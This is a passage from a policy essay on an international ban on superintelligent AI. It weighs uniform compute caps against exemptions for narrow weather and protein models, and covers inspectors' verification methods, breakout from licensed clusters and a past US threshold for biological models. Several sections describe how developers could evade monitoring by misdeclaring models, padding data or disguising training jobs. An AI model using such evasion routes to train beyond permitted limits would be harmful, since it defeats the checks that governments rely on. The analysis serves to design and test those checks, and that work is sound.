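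A cap might also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design used in current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³ if the trend held. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few old ideas at larger scale. If so, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop much of the progress. The evidence is limited because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and figures beyond that are extrapolated.

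*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the same effect with time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

Because some algorithms work better at larger scales, exempting narrow systems is also more dangerous. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A developer who passed off a large general model as narrow would gain both the extra compute and the methods that work well only at that scale.

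Researchers can still discover new methods with small runs, however. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed with only the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much. Even so, the full benefit of a method discovered on a few chips may appear only in a very large run.

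Ho suspects that better data explains more of the progress than better algorithms. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer under a cap could do the same with an existing general model as the teacher, but distillation mostly copies abilities that already exist. Under a ban, nobody would have trained a superintelligent teacher, so estimates of how fast smaller models catch up with larger ones may exaggerate how soon a model under the cap would become dangerous in new ways. (This last step is a reconstruction.)

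### Who pays when the cap falls

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Under a uniform cap, an emergency reduction prompted by a new way of training chatbots could stop a weather model's training partway through.

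Better general methods endanger everyone, but lowering a uniform cap in response would also restrict scientists whose own methods may not have improved, which is a strong argument against such a cap. With an exemption, the authority could keep lowering the cap for general models and leave protein models alone. But each reduction would widen the gap between what an honest general developer may train and what a dishonest one could train under the exemption. With a cap of 10²³ and an exemption up to 10²⁵, a developer who lied successfully could use 100 times as much compute.

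Heim and Koessler suggest a possible compromise when they call "effective compute" a promising measure for further research. Effective compute is the training total multiplied by the gain from better methods. A cap on it would tighten automatically for a language model that used an efficient new technique, and a weather model that gained nothing from the technique would keep its full allowance. The authority would have to know the gain from each technique in each field, which is hard enough for language models alone. It would also need to know which field a model belonged to, so a developer could gain by misdeclaring it. (The application to narrow systems is a reconstruction.)

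### Is compute a poor measure of danger?

Hooker objects more broadly that compute thresholds rest on an uncertain and rapidly changing relationship between compute and risk. Small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models submitted each day rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker adds that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number.

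Most of these comparisons are between a newer model and an older one, so they mainly show how fast methods and data improve. They are strong evidence against a cap that stays fixed for years. They are weaker evidence about whether more compute makes a model more capable when the methods are the same, which is the relationship a regularly updated cap would depend on.

A single threshold also treats fields unevenly. For example, models that cover many languages need extra compute for each one. Hooker therefore doubts that one threshold suits every field, but warns that separate thresholds would give governments more work and developers more loopholes. The essay recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to the distribution of new models, combined with several other measures of risk. That could suit a rule that selects models for examination. But a ban tied to the top few percent of models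 would always prohibit something, even in a year when every model was harmless.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. But this defence mainly concerns duties such as registration, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. For rules that restrict what developers may do with a model, the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. By that standard, the lack of a better measure would not be enough to justify a uniform cap on narrow systems.

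### Compute used after training

General models can do better without more training if they run for longer, as can the protein tools that pick the best of many candidate structures. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques improve a model's performance by 5 to 20 times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute when it runs. None of the threshold laws the paper reviews places any duty on this use of compute.

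The effect has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance often plateaus, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times as much compute when it runs. It also explains why a combined limit on the compute used to train and run a model would be awkward. Training happens before release, but the compute spent on running a model depends on each user, so the same model might be legal for one customer and illegal for another.

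Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of this compute may need large clusters, which the MIRI regime would already monitor. Inspectors could then see the activity, but the draft permits people to run existing models, and someone would still have to decide which uses to stop. Governments would face this problem with or without an exemption for narrow systems. It makes a uniform cap less reliable as a backstop, although an undetected general model above the cap would also benefit from extra running time and would start out stronger.

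### Restricting research as well

MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to keep the authority from having to lower the cap as far. Scher and colleagues name three dangers in leaving research unrestricted. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. A single invention could arrive with little warning, as the transformer did when it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. And a different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start.

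Governments might struggle to enforce the restrictions because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and intelligence work. Scher warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, who could avoid them by moving to an uncooperative country.

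The research ban also brings back some of the judgement about purpose that a uniform cap was meant to avoid. Someone has to decide whether a new technique is narrow, and a developer could describe work meant to improve general models as medical research. Wrongly allowing that work might do less harm than wrongly approving a huge training run, because the cap would still limit what anyone could build with the technique. But each improvement that gets through weakens that protection until the authority lowers the cap again.

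AI systems could make this harder. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. It treats the increase as a sign of help from AI. The MIRI agreement would leave existing models running, and Barnett expects that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if those models became able to do much of the research. The authority would then have to monitor what people did with the models, or keep cutting a cap that also applied to weather and protein models.

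## What must inspectors know to enforce each rule?

To enforce a uniform cap, inspectors have to find the chips, work out how much arithmetic they did, and make sure nobody has split one large run into several smaller ones. To enforce a raised cap or a licence, they must also know what kind of model the developer is training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors check that the declared uses of chips are accurate and legal, and that there are no undeclared uses. Some rules need only a small part of this. If a treaty limited how many chips a country could own, inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody had hidden a large cluster, and they wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. A training-compute cap depends on how people use their chips, so even a uniform cap needs more checking.

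| Rule | What inspectors must know about the chips | What they must know about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on owning chips | Location, number and speed | Nothing |
| Uniform cap | The same, plus running time and whether the chips were training | Total compute, including any earlier run it builds on |
| Raised cap | The same as for a uniform cap | Total compute, and whether the model is narrow |
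| Licensed exception | The same, plus whether the chips run only the licensed job | Whether the run matches its licence from start to finish |
| No cap for narrow systems | The same, for every model that does not qualify | Whether the model is narrow |

### Finding the chips

The MIRI agreement relies on a register of chips. Under Article V, governments have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and to report the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the agency certifies their destruction.

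Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a data centre with 100,000 chips easily, and one with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, since nobody has yet tried to compile a register of clusters. Someone with a hidden cluster could evade any of the rules in the table, so exempting narrow systems doesn't change how hard inspectors must search.

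Inspectors must also know whether separate runs belong together. The MIRI agreement treats chips in different buildings as a single cluster if they work on a job together or have a fast enough connection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that verification must reach small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a rule covers runs above a certain size, inspectors could look for discrepancies half that size, so that two small violations could not add up to a large one unnoticed.

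To enforce a uniform cap, inspectors also need to know which earlier model, if any, a developer started from. This requires some record of each model's history, but not its purpose.

### How long a cluster takes to reach the cap

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed in an 8-bit format, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The table applies that rate to clusters of different sizes.

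| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The times for the largest clusters are probably too short, because chips that train one model together spend part of their time waiting for each other.

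The first row shows why the agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, and the other rows show why a register is not enough. In the 90 days between updates, a cluster of 1,000 chips could train seven models at the cap. Article VII therefore requires continuous on-site monitoring at every declared facility. The methods it lists are resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and features built into the chips.

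### From chip time to FLOP

From the number of chips and the length of a run, inspectors can calculate only the most compute the run could have used. At the MIRI speed, the 2,000 chips that trained the DNA model Evo 2 would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, almost seven times what the training actually took. An equally slow run that used half the cap would appear to have used more than three times the cap.

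Baker and colleagues call the task of matching chip time to declared work "compute accounting". Inspectors could measure chip-hours with electricity meters on the servers, assume that the operator uses the chips efficiently, and ask it to explain the total. They have to assume high efficiency because an operator who did better than the assumption would have uncounted compute to spare. But then an honest operator with slow code can't explain all of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice, and giving honest operators technical help to reach it.

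This problem may fall hardest on narrow scientific models, since researchers have often put less work into making them run fast. GraphCast, the weather model, uses its hardware poorly. Inspectors enforcing a uniform cap would have to either penalise slow code or examine the job itself. (The application to scientific models is an inference.)

Inspectors can examine a job by asking the operator to declare it and to keep the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. They then choose a stretch of the run, repeat it on chips they trust and compare the results. Repeating 1% of a run at the cap would take 10²² FLOP, or about a week on 16 H100s. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same check would take ten weeks on those chips.

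The results of a rerun must be close enough to the originals to compare. This can be difficult because programs often make random choices, and chips can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. For finished models, Baker and colleagues find fairly simple fixes, such as recording the random choices in advance and using whole-number arithmetic. They consider detecting data and code designed to defeat a rerun an open research problem.

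### Is the job training at all?

Even under a uniform cap, inspectors have to distinguish training from physics simulations and from running existing models, either of which can occupy thousands of chips for months.

Four studies from 2026 suggest that inspectors could often tell the difference from outside the software.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They took readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, which included training, running trained models, and other software. Their program correctly decided whether a job was training 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other jobs as training, or about 30 in a data centre with 1,000 such jobs. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the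 hardest disguised jobs when it had not seen that kind of disguise before. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings, so the method needs chips whose readings nobody can falsify.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that dependence by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, running finished models, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. An inspector could own the probe but would need physical access to the chip and probably a permanent presence on site.

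Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current while an H200 did permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, whereas the programs in the other two studies had to learn what training looks like. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The rate comes from a single alarm on a single chip, so it could be far off, but a large site would still need a way to combine the signals from many chips.

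The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor gave an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. If the recording included prohibited work, the monitor could miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they knew to be training.

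Monitoring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how to detect large training runs from the dip in power use about once a second, when the chips switch from heavy calculation to exchanging results. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, that is about three false alarms at each site, unless inspectors combine the evidence over longer periods.

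The researchers simulated the power data instead of measuring it at a real data centre. They also point out that the meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it. A conventional weather simulation might do so if its chips also alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Inspectors enforcing a uniform cap could then question a weather service that had never trained an AI model.

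To resolve such a case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could move the simulation to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network so that inspectors could use their usual checks. Inspectors could also examine the code or develop a special check for that kind of simulation. The first two options would make scientists change their work for the inspectors, while the other two would require inspectors to learn about the work itself. Even then, inspectors would need to establish only that it was not training.

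Under Article VII of the MIRI agreement, an operator must switch off its chips if the agency can't get enough assurance about what they are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Until then, resident inspectors would have to do much of the checking, and some legitimate simulations might have to stop. A uniform cap does not remove this difficulty, which applies to every rule in the table except a limit on ownership.

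### What a licence adds

None of the four studies tested whether a monitor could tell a narrow model in training from a general one. A detector that recognises any training is useful under a uniform cap, but it helps little at a site licensed to train, where inspectors must distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. They could record the approved run and look for departures from it, as Kimpson did with other permitted work, but a change of training data might not alter the current.

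Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence. The MIRI agreement already gives them most of it, since the agency sees the code, the data and copies of the model for every run above 10²² FLOP. The agency also approves in advance the small changes developers may make during the run. An inspector could use the same evidence to judge whether the model is narrow.

The training data are probably the most informative evidence, because a protein model and a language model can share much of their code. Inspectors cannot read trillions of training examples, but they can check a random sample. If 1% of the examples did not belong to the declared field, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one in 10,000 did not belong, inspectors would need a sample of 30,000 for the same probability. They must also be able to recognise the misplaced examples and know that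 the developer trained on the data it showed them. Rerunning part of the training can help establish that the data are the same.

Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could check a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because training on a small remainder uses too little compute to detect reliably. A licence requiring "no general text at all" would therefore be harder to enforce than one requiring "almost entirely protein sequences", though the looser requirement gives a dishonest developer more room to include other data.

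Tests of the partly trained model can make up for some of this. If a supposed weather model could answer questions about medicine, inspectors would know that something was wrong, whatever they had found in the data. Testing at several points also lets them stop a run before the model is finished. But a model that lacks an ability when tested might still acquire it later through fine-tuning, so a licence would need to cover what the developer does with the model afterwards. Under a uniform cap, inspectors would only have to add the compute for the later training to the total.

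Employees are another source, and they know things that meters cannot measure. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. The remaining layers are features on the chips, devices that record network traffic, and outside sensors such as power meters. Governments could set up the three that rely on people fairly soon. An engineer on a false medical project would probably notice that it was training on computer code. But narrow projects may have smaller teams than frontier models do, which would leave fewer people who could speak up. (The point about team size is an inference.)

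### Trade secrets and patient data

Rivals would learn little about building better models from a register of chips. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of how chips are used much more sensitive, because they include model weights and algorithms. An enemy could use a register to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same danger when they gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

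Developers of narrow systems may have the most to lose from disclosing their data, because the quality of specialised data matters so much in their fields. A drug company's advantage might lie in measurements that nobody else has, and it would have to open these to international staff to get a carve-out from the MIRI agreement. The agreement reduces the risk of leaks by requiring supervised access and access logs, and by forbidding inspectors to take storage devices out of the building. But under Article IV, the agency also shares information about declared runs with both governments.

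Rerunning a medical model's training job requires somebody to keep the training data, which may include confidential patient records. Baker and colleagues warn that storing these records could increase the risk of leaks and conflict with data protection rules. They suggest short storage periods, encryption, or keeping the records in the owner's country.

Technology could make it possible to check compliance without exposing developers' secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and secure together. Developers would first record a digital fingerprint of the data and code used in each job. They would later send the encrypted originals to the centre, where a program would check that they matched the fingerprint and obeyed the rules. Neither government would see the secrets, and only the result would leave the building. The fingerprints could come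 from security features already present in some leading chips, or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take as little as several months of focused work to build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years.

This arrangement suits a compute cap well, because a program can add up operations and report whether the total is under the limit. A check for narrowness is harder to automate. Someone has to write a program that decides whether a collection of data is really confined to one field, and people may have to look at the doubtful cases. Baker and colleagues note that human review poses more confidentiality problems than automated tests. The advantage of a uniform cap may therefore grow as the technology improves, since automation could remove most of the disclosure needed for counting, but less of what is needed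 for judging purpose. (This comparison is a reconstruction.)

The MIRI agreement, however, gives up most of this advantage. It sets one cap by default, but developers must disclose their code and data for runs as small as a hundredth of that cap. The developer of a weather model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore disclose nearly as much as one with a licence for 3 × 10²⁴. A uniform cap would have to drop this detailed approval to protect trade secrets, but the authority could then no longer check smaller runs for forbidden techniques.

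### Breakout from a licensed cluster

A licence for a very large narrow model also gives its developer a lawful training cluster. Suppose a weather service is permitted a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to finish it in 100 days. At the MIRI speed, it would need about 1,200 H100s. If its government left the agreement and used the cluster to train a general model, the new run would pass the 10²⁴ cap after 10 days and match the weather model's training compute after 100.

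The authority could lengthen that time by limiting the number of chips as well as the FLOP. (This condition is a suggestion based on the arithmetic. The agreement does not set it out.)

| Time allowed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run | H100 chips needed | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP after a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,900 | 3 days |
| 100 days | 1,200 | 10 days |
| 1 year | 320 | 5 weeks |

A slower run delays the scientists, but it also gives other countries more time to respond. Raising the cap without limiting chips would let the developer choose the speed, and the developer would usually prefer the faster run.

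Licensing one cluster of 1,200 chips would probably add little to the risk of breakout, because the MIRI agreement would leave very large data centres running existing models, some with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A uniform cap would not prevent breakout from those data centres either, because it limits the compute used for each model, not the number of chips anyone operates. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to break out if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, but they prefer to keep the chips in use under supervision.

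Licensed clusters matter more if the authority makes other data centres unsuitable for training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. Article VII lets the agency limit those connections, so that a data centre could run a chatbot but could not easily train one. A licensed cluster would have to keep its fast connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware limits, such as chips that stop working when a run exceeds a set FLOP total. The authority would have to lift these limits for a licensed run too, and the chip itself could not detect whether the run was training a weather model or a general one.

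Countries would have little time to react to a breakout. A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the cap in 28 hours, while the MIRI agreement's dispute procedure gives an accused government 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. Building superintelligence might take far more compute than the cap allows, but the procedure is still too slow to be the main defence. Inspectors at the site would need the power to pause the chips while the governments argued, and Article VII allows for remote shutdown devices that could do this. Scher and colleagues also want the chips gathered in a limited number of declared places, partly because other countries could then disable them more easily.

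## Should some narrow systems face a lower cap?

Most checks on narrow systems exist to catch developers who lie, but an accurately described model can still be dangerous. A model that designs proteins can help a drug company, and it could also help someone make a biological weapon. A model that designs computer chips could speed up the AI development that a ban is supposed to stop. Either risk could give a government reason to set a lower cap for an honestly declared narrow system than for a chatbot.

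The United States has come closest to such a rule, with a separate compute threshold for biological models that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025.

### The threshold for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for any model and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, including tests of whether it made biological weapons easier to obtain. The order did not prohibit training above either threshold, and both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce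 set new ones.

The clause gives no reason for making the biological threshold a thousand times lower. A plausible one is that biological models were much smaller. The largest then known, the protein model xTrimo, had taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every biological model by a factor of more than 160. (This is a reconstruction.)

The worry behind the threshold is better documented. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people could use biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to get them past screening. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a government request for public comment published in the Federal Register in 2024, raises the same concern and urges developers to address it before the models become more capable and easier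 to obtain.

Epoch AI found in early 2024 that only one model, xTrimo, had clearly crossed the lower threshold. The Chinese company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University had trained it on 768 Nvidia A100 chips between January and June 2023, and an American reporting rule could hardly reach either of them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Successors to these models could have crossed it within about a year, because training compute for biological sequence models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. ESM3, the largest Evo 2 and ESMC 6B have since crossed it.

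Galactica, a language model for scientific text, had probably already escaped the lower threshold through the loophole that Hooker described, keeping biological data below half of the total. It took more than 10²³ operations to train and learned partly from protein and DNA databases, but those data were a minority of its training set. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could learn from all 7 billion or so known protein sequences without its developer having to report it. If proteins average 300 letters and each letter is one token, the sequences would make up about a fifth of that model's data. Its developer would then use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on biology, twenty times the lower threshold.

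### What replaced it

The Commerce Department never settled how to treat biological models. Its proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models above 10²³ to "a separate survey". It also repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. Few biological models meet this definition, since most have tens of millions to a few billion parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

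In December 2024, five U.S. senators from both parties proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they were either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. Narrow models in those fields would therefore have faced the same threshold as general-purpose ones. Every known biological model used less than a fortieth of that compute, so the biology clause would have covered nothing at first. Congress did not pass the bill.

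Federal policy has since concentrated on the step from a design on a computer to a physical sample. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the Trump administration's plan to make every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan would enforce this requirement instead of relying on institutions to attest that they comply. Biden's order introduced the idea of tying screening to federal money, and Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed it.

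Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a design came from a large model, a small one or a textbook, as long as the software detects the danger. But Microsoft researchers found that some AI-generated sequences could pass the software then in use, which prompted work on better detection.

The government is also building its own scientific models under the Genesis Mission. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order that launched it calls for "risk-based cybersecurity measures" to protect the data. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists among them protecting biological tools and datasets, and making weapon materials harder to get.

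### Which biological tools look hazardous?

The most systematic assessment so far is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team collected 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, mostly through a literature search (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). It identified 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 of those to cover different tasks and designs. It gave each of the 57 a score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

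RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. RAND is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear.

These ratings rank tools for closer study. They do not show that anyone could build a weapon with a Red tool, and Zakaria's first recommendation for the priority tools is urgent, more in-depth testing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative and weak in method. It concluded that the language models and biological tools of that time posed no immediate risk. The ratings and the review could both be right, because a tool can have worrying abilities while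 the other steps in making a weapon remain hard.

General AI systems might remove some of that difficulty. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI agents can already choose and operate some biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Zakaria makes a similar point about connecting design tools to general models that plan and reason. The danger of a narrow tool therefore depends partly on which general models people can use with it, and the MIRI agreement would leave existing general models available.

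### Does compute predict the hazard?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The Global Risk Index does not score training compute, and few biology models have a known compute figure to compare with its ratings.

The indirect evidence points to a weak link between compute and risk in biological AI tools. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for these tools' abilities and risks, and warns that compute thresholds may fail to find the dangerous ones. Compute limits biological AI less than data does, and Epoch AI suspects it matters even less for abilities related to misuse. Zakaria adds that developers can build many of the tools with modest compute and open data, so controls on chip exports often miss them.

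A rough bound is possible. By the end of 2025 the best-known biological models above 10²³ FLOP were xTrimo, ESM3 and the largest Evo 2. Even if all three were among the 13 Red tools, a cap at 10²³ would have missed the other ten, unless some of those were large models with unpublished figures. The cap would also have stopped all three whatever their rating. (This is an inference from the published counts.)

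A single cap on biological models would also affect them unevenly, in a way that doesn't reflect how dangerous they are. The largest protein language models take about ten times as much training compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. A limit low enough to affect the specialised tools would rule out most large protein language models, and one that spared the language models would hardly affect the specialised tools.

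A training cap also can't affect tools that are already public. Developers have released open weights for about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database and the code to run them for 58%, and nobody can withdraw a tool once it is released. Critics of compute limits therefore prefer to control data and access. Some developers already filter their training data. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, for example, were trained without certain viral and other pathogen sequences. Such filtering is a limited safeguard for an open model, because later training can restore a missing ability. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological models other than frontier language models.

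The case for a lower cap is strongest where these alternatives fail. Only 2.5% of the models in the database have a documented risk assessment, so a government cannot count on developers to notice a hazard. Compute is something an inspector can learn before training, when refusing a run still prevents the open release. And if new biological data let models grow, hazardous abilities might come to depend on scale more than they do now. (This defence is a reconstruction.)

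These points support examining large biological models early better than they support forbidding them. The 2023 order called only for early examination. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would already examine any run above 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the order's biological threshold. A cap at 10²³ FLOP would add only a prohibition, and it would apply to ESMC 6B as well as to anything dangerous. The agreement doesn't require biologists to examine the biological runs, and adding that requirement would hinder science much less than a cap.

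Through the same loophole as in the 2023 order, a lower cap could even push developers in the wrong direction. Suppose a ban capped general models at 10²⁴ FLOP and mainly biological ones at 10²³. A developer who padded a protein model's data with ordinary text could use ten times as much compute, and the resulting model would be more general than the one the developer first planned. Counting the compute spent on biological data, whatever its share of the total, would remove that incentive, but inspectors would then have to sort the training data by subject. (The example and the remedy are both reconstructions.)

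### Narrow tools for AI research

Some narrow systems could help advance the AI development that a ban is meant to limit. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps, and matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training an AI model. AlphaChip, also from Google, arranges the components of computer chips, including Google's own AI chips.

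The danger is that the tool could discover a more efficient training method. That method would help every developer who learned it, even those who had never used the tool, and the authority would have to lower the cap for general models again.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would probably not exempt such systems, because the Director-General would have little reason to judge them "safe". But it would restrict them mainly through its research rules. Article VIII restricts research into better training methods and the design of better AI chips. It does not mention AI tools that do this research, but the ban presumably applies whether people or AI systems do the work. Countries must not assist banned research, and the draft counts "providing controlled tools" as assistance.

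| Activity | Under the training limits | Under the research rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chip-design model with 10²¹ FLOP | Legal without a report | Doubtful if the model is meant for AI chips |
| Training the same kind of model with 10²³ FLOP | Needs inspectors' approval | The same |
| Using the finished model to design better AI chips | No limit, because nothing is training | Restricted |
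| Using an existing chatbot to search for better training methods | No limit, because nothing is training | Restricted if the improvement is large |

(The entries are a reading of the draft, which does not discuss these cases.)

A chip-design model's purpose is hard to establish, because a tool that lays out phone chips may also be able to lay out AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates the two. A developer could honestly declare that its tool is for phone chips and then sell it to someone who uses it to design AI chips, so a licence would have to cover the customers as well as the training run.

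A lower training cap would catch such a tool only if it were large, and the last row of the table involves no new training. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system of this kind, general language models propose programs and an automatic test keeps the best. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They were not very worried in August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. That judgement is now 16 months old, and there is some reason to revisit it, because Epoch AI attributes a growing share of difficult programming at OpenAI to AI help.

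The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would treat these tools more strictly than the MIRI draft would, because the Act's precursor traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

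## What happened when arms treaties set limits that ignored declared purpose?

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a nuclear explosion for digging a canal could be no larger than the size allowed for a nuclear weapons test, because neither could be sure which kind the other was setting off. Both countries kept to the limit fairly well for as long as they continued testing. Later treaties on missiles and chemical weapons contain similar rules, with mixed results.

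### The same limit for bombs and canals

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT, from March 1976. An earlier treaty had already banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The limit was a real constraint. In the memoir *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, one of the American negotiators, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above that size between 1972 and 1976.

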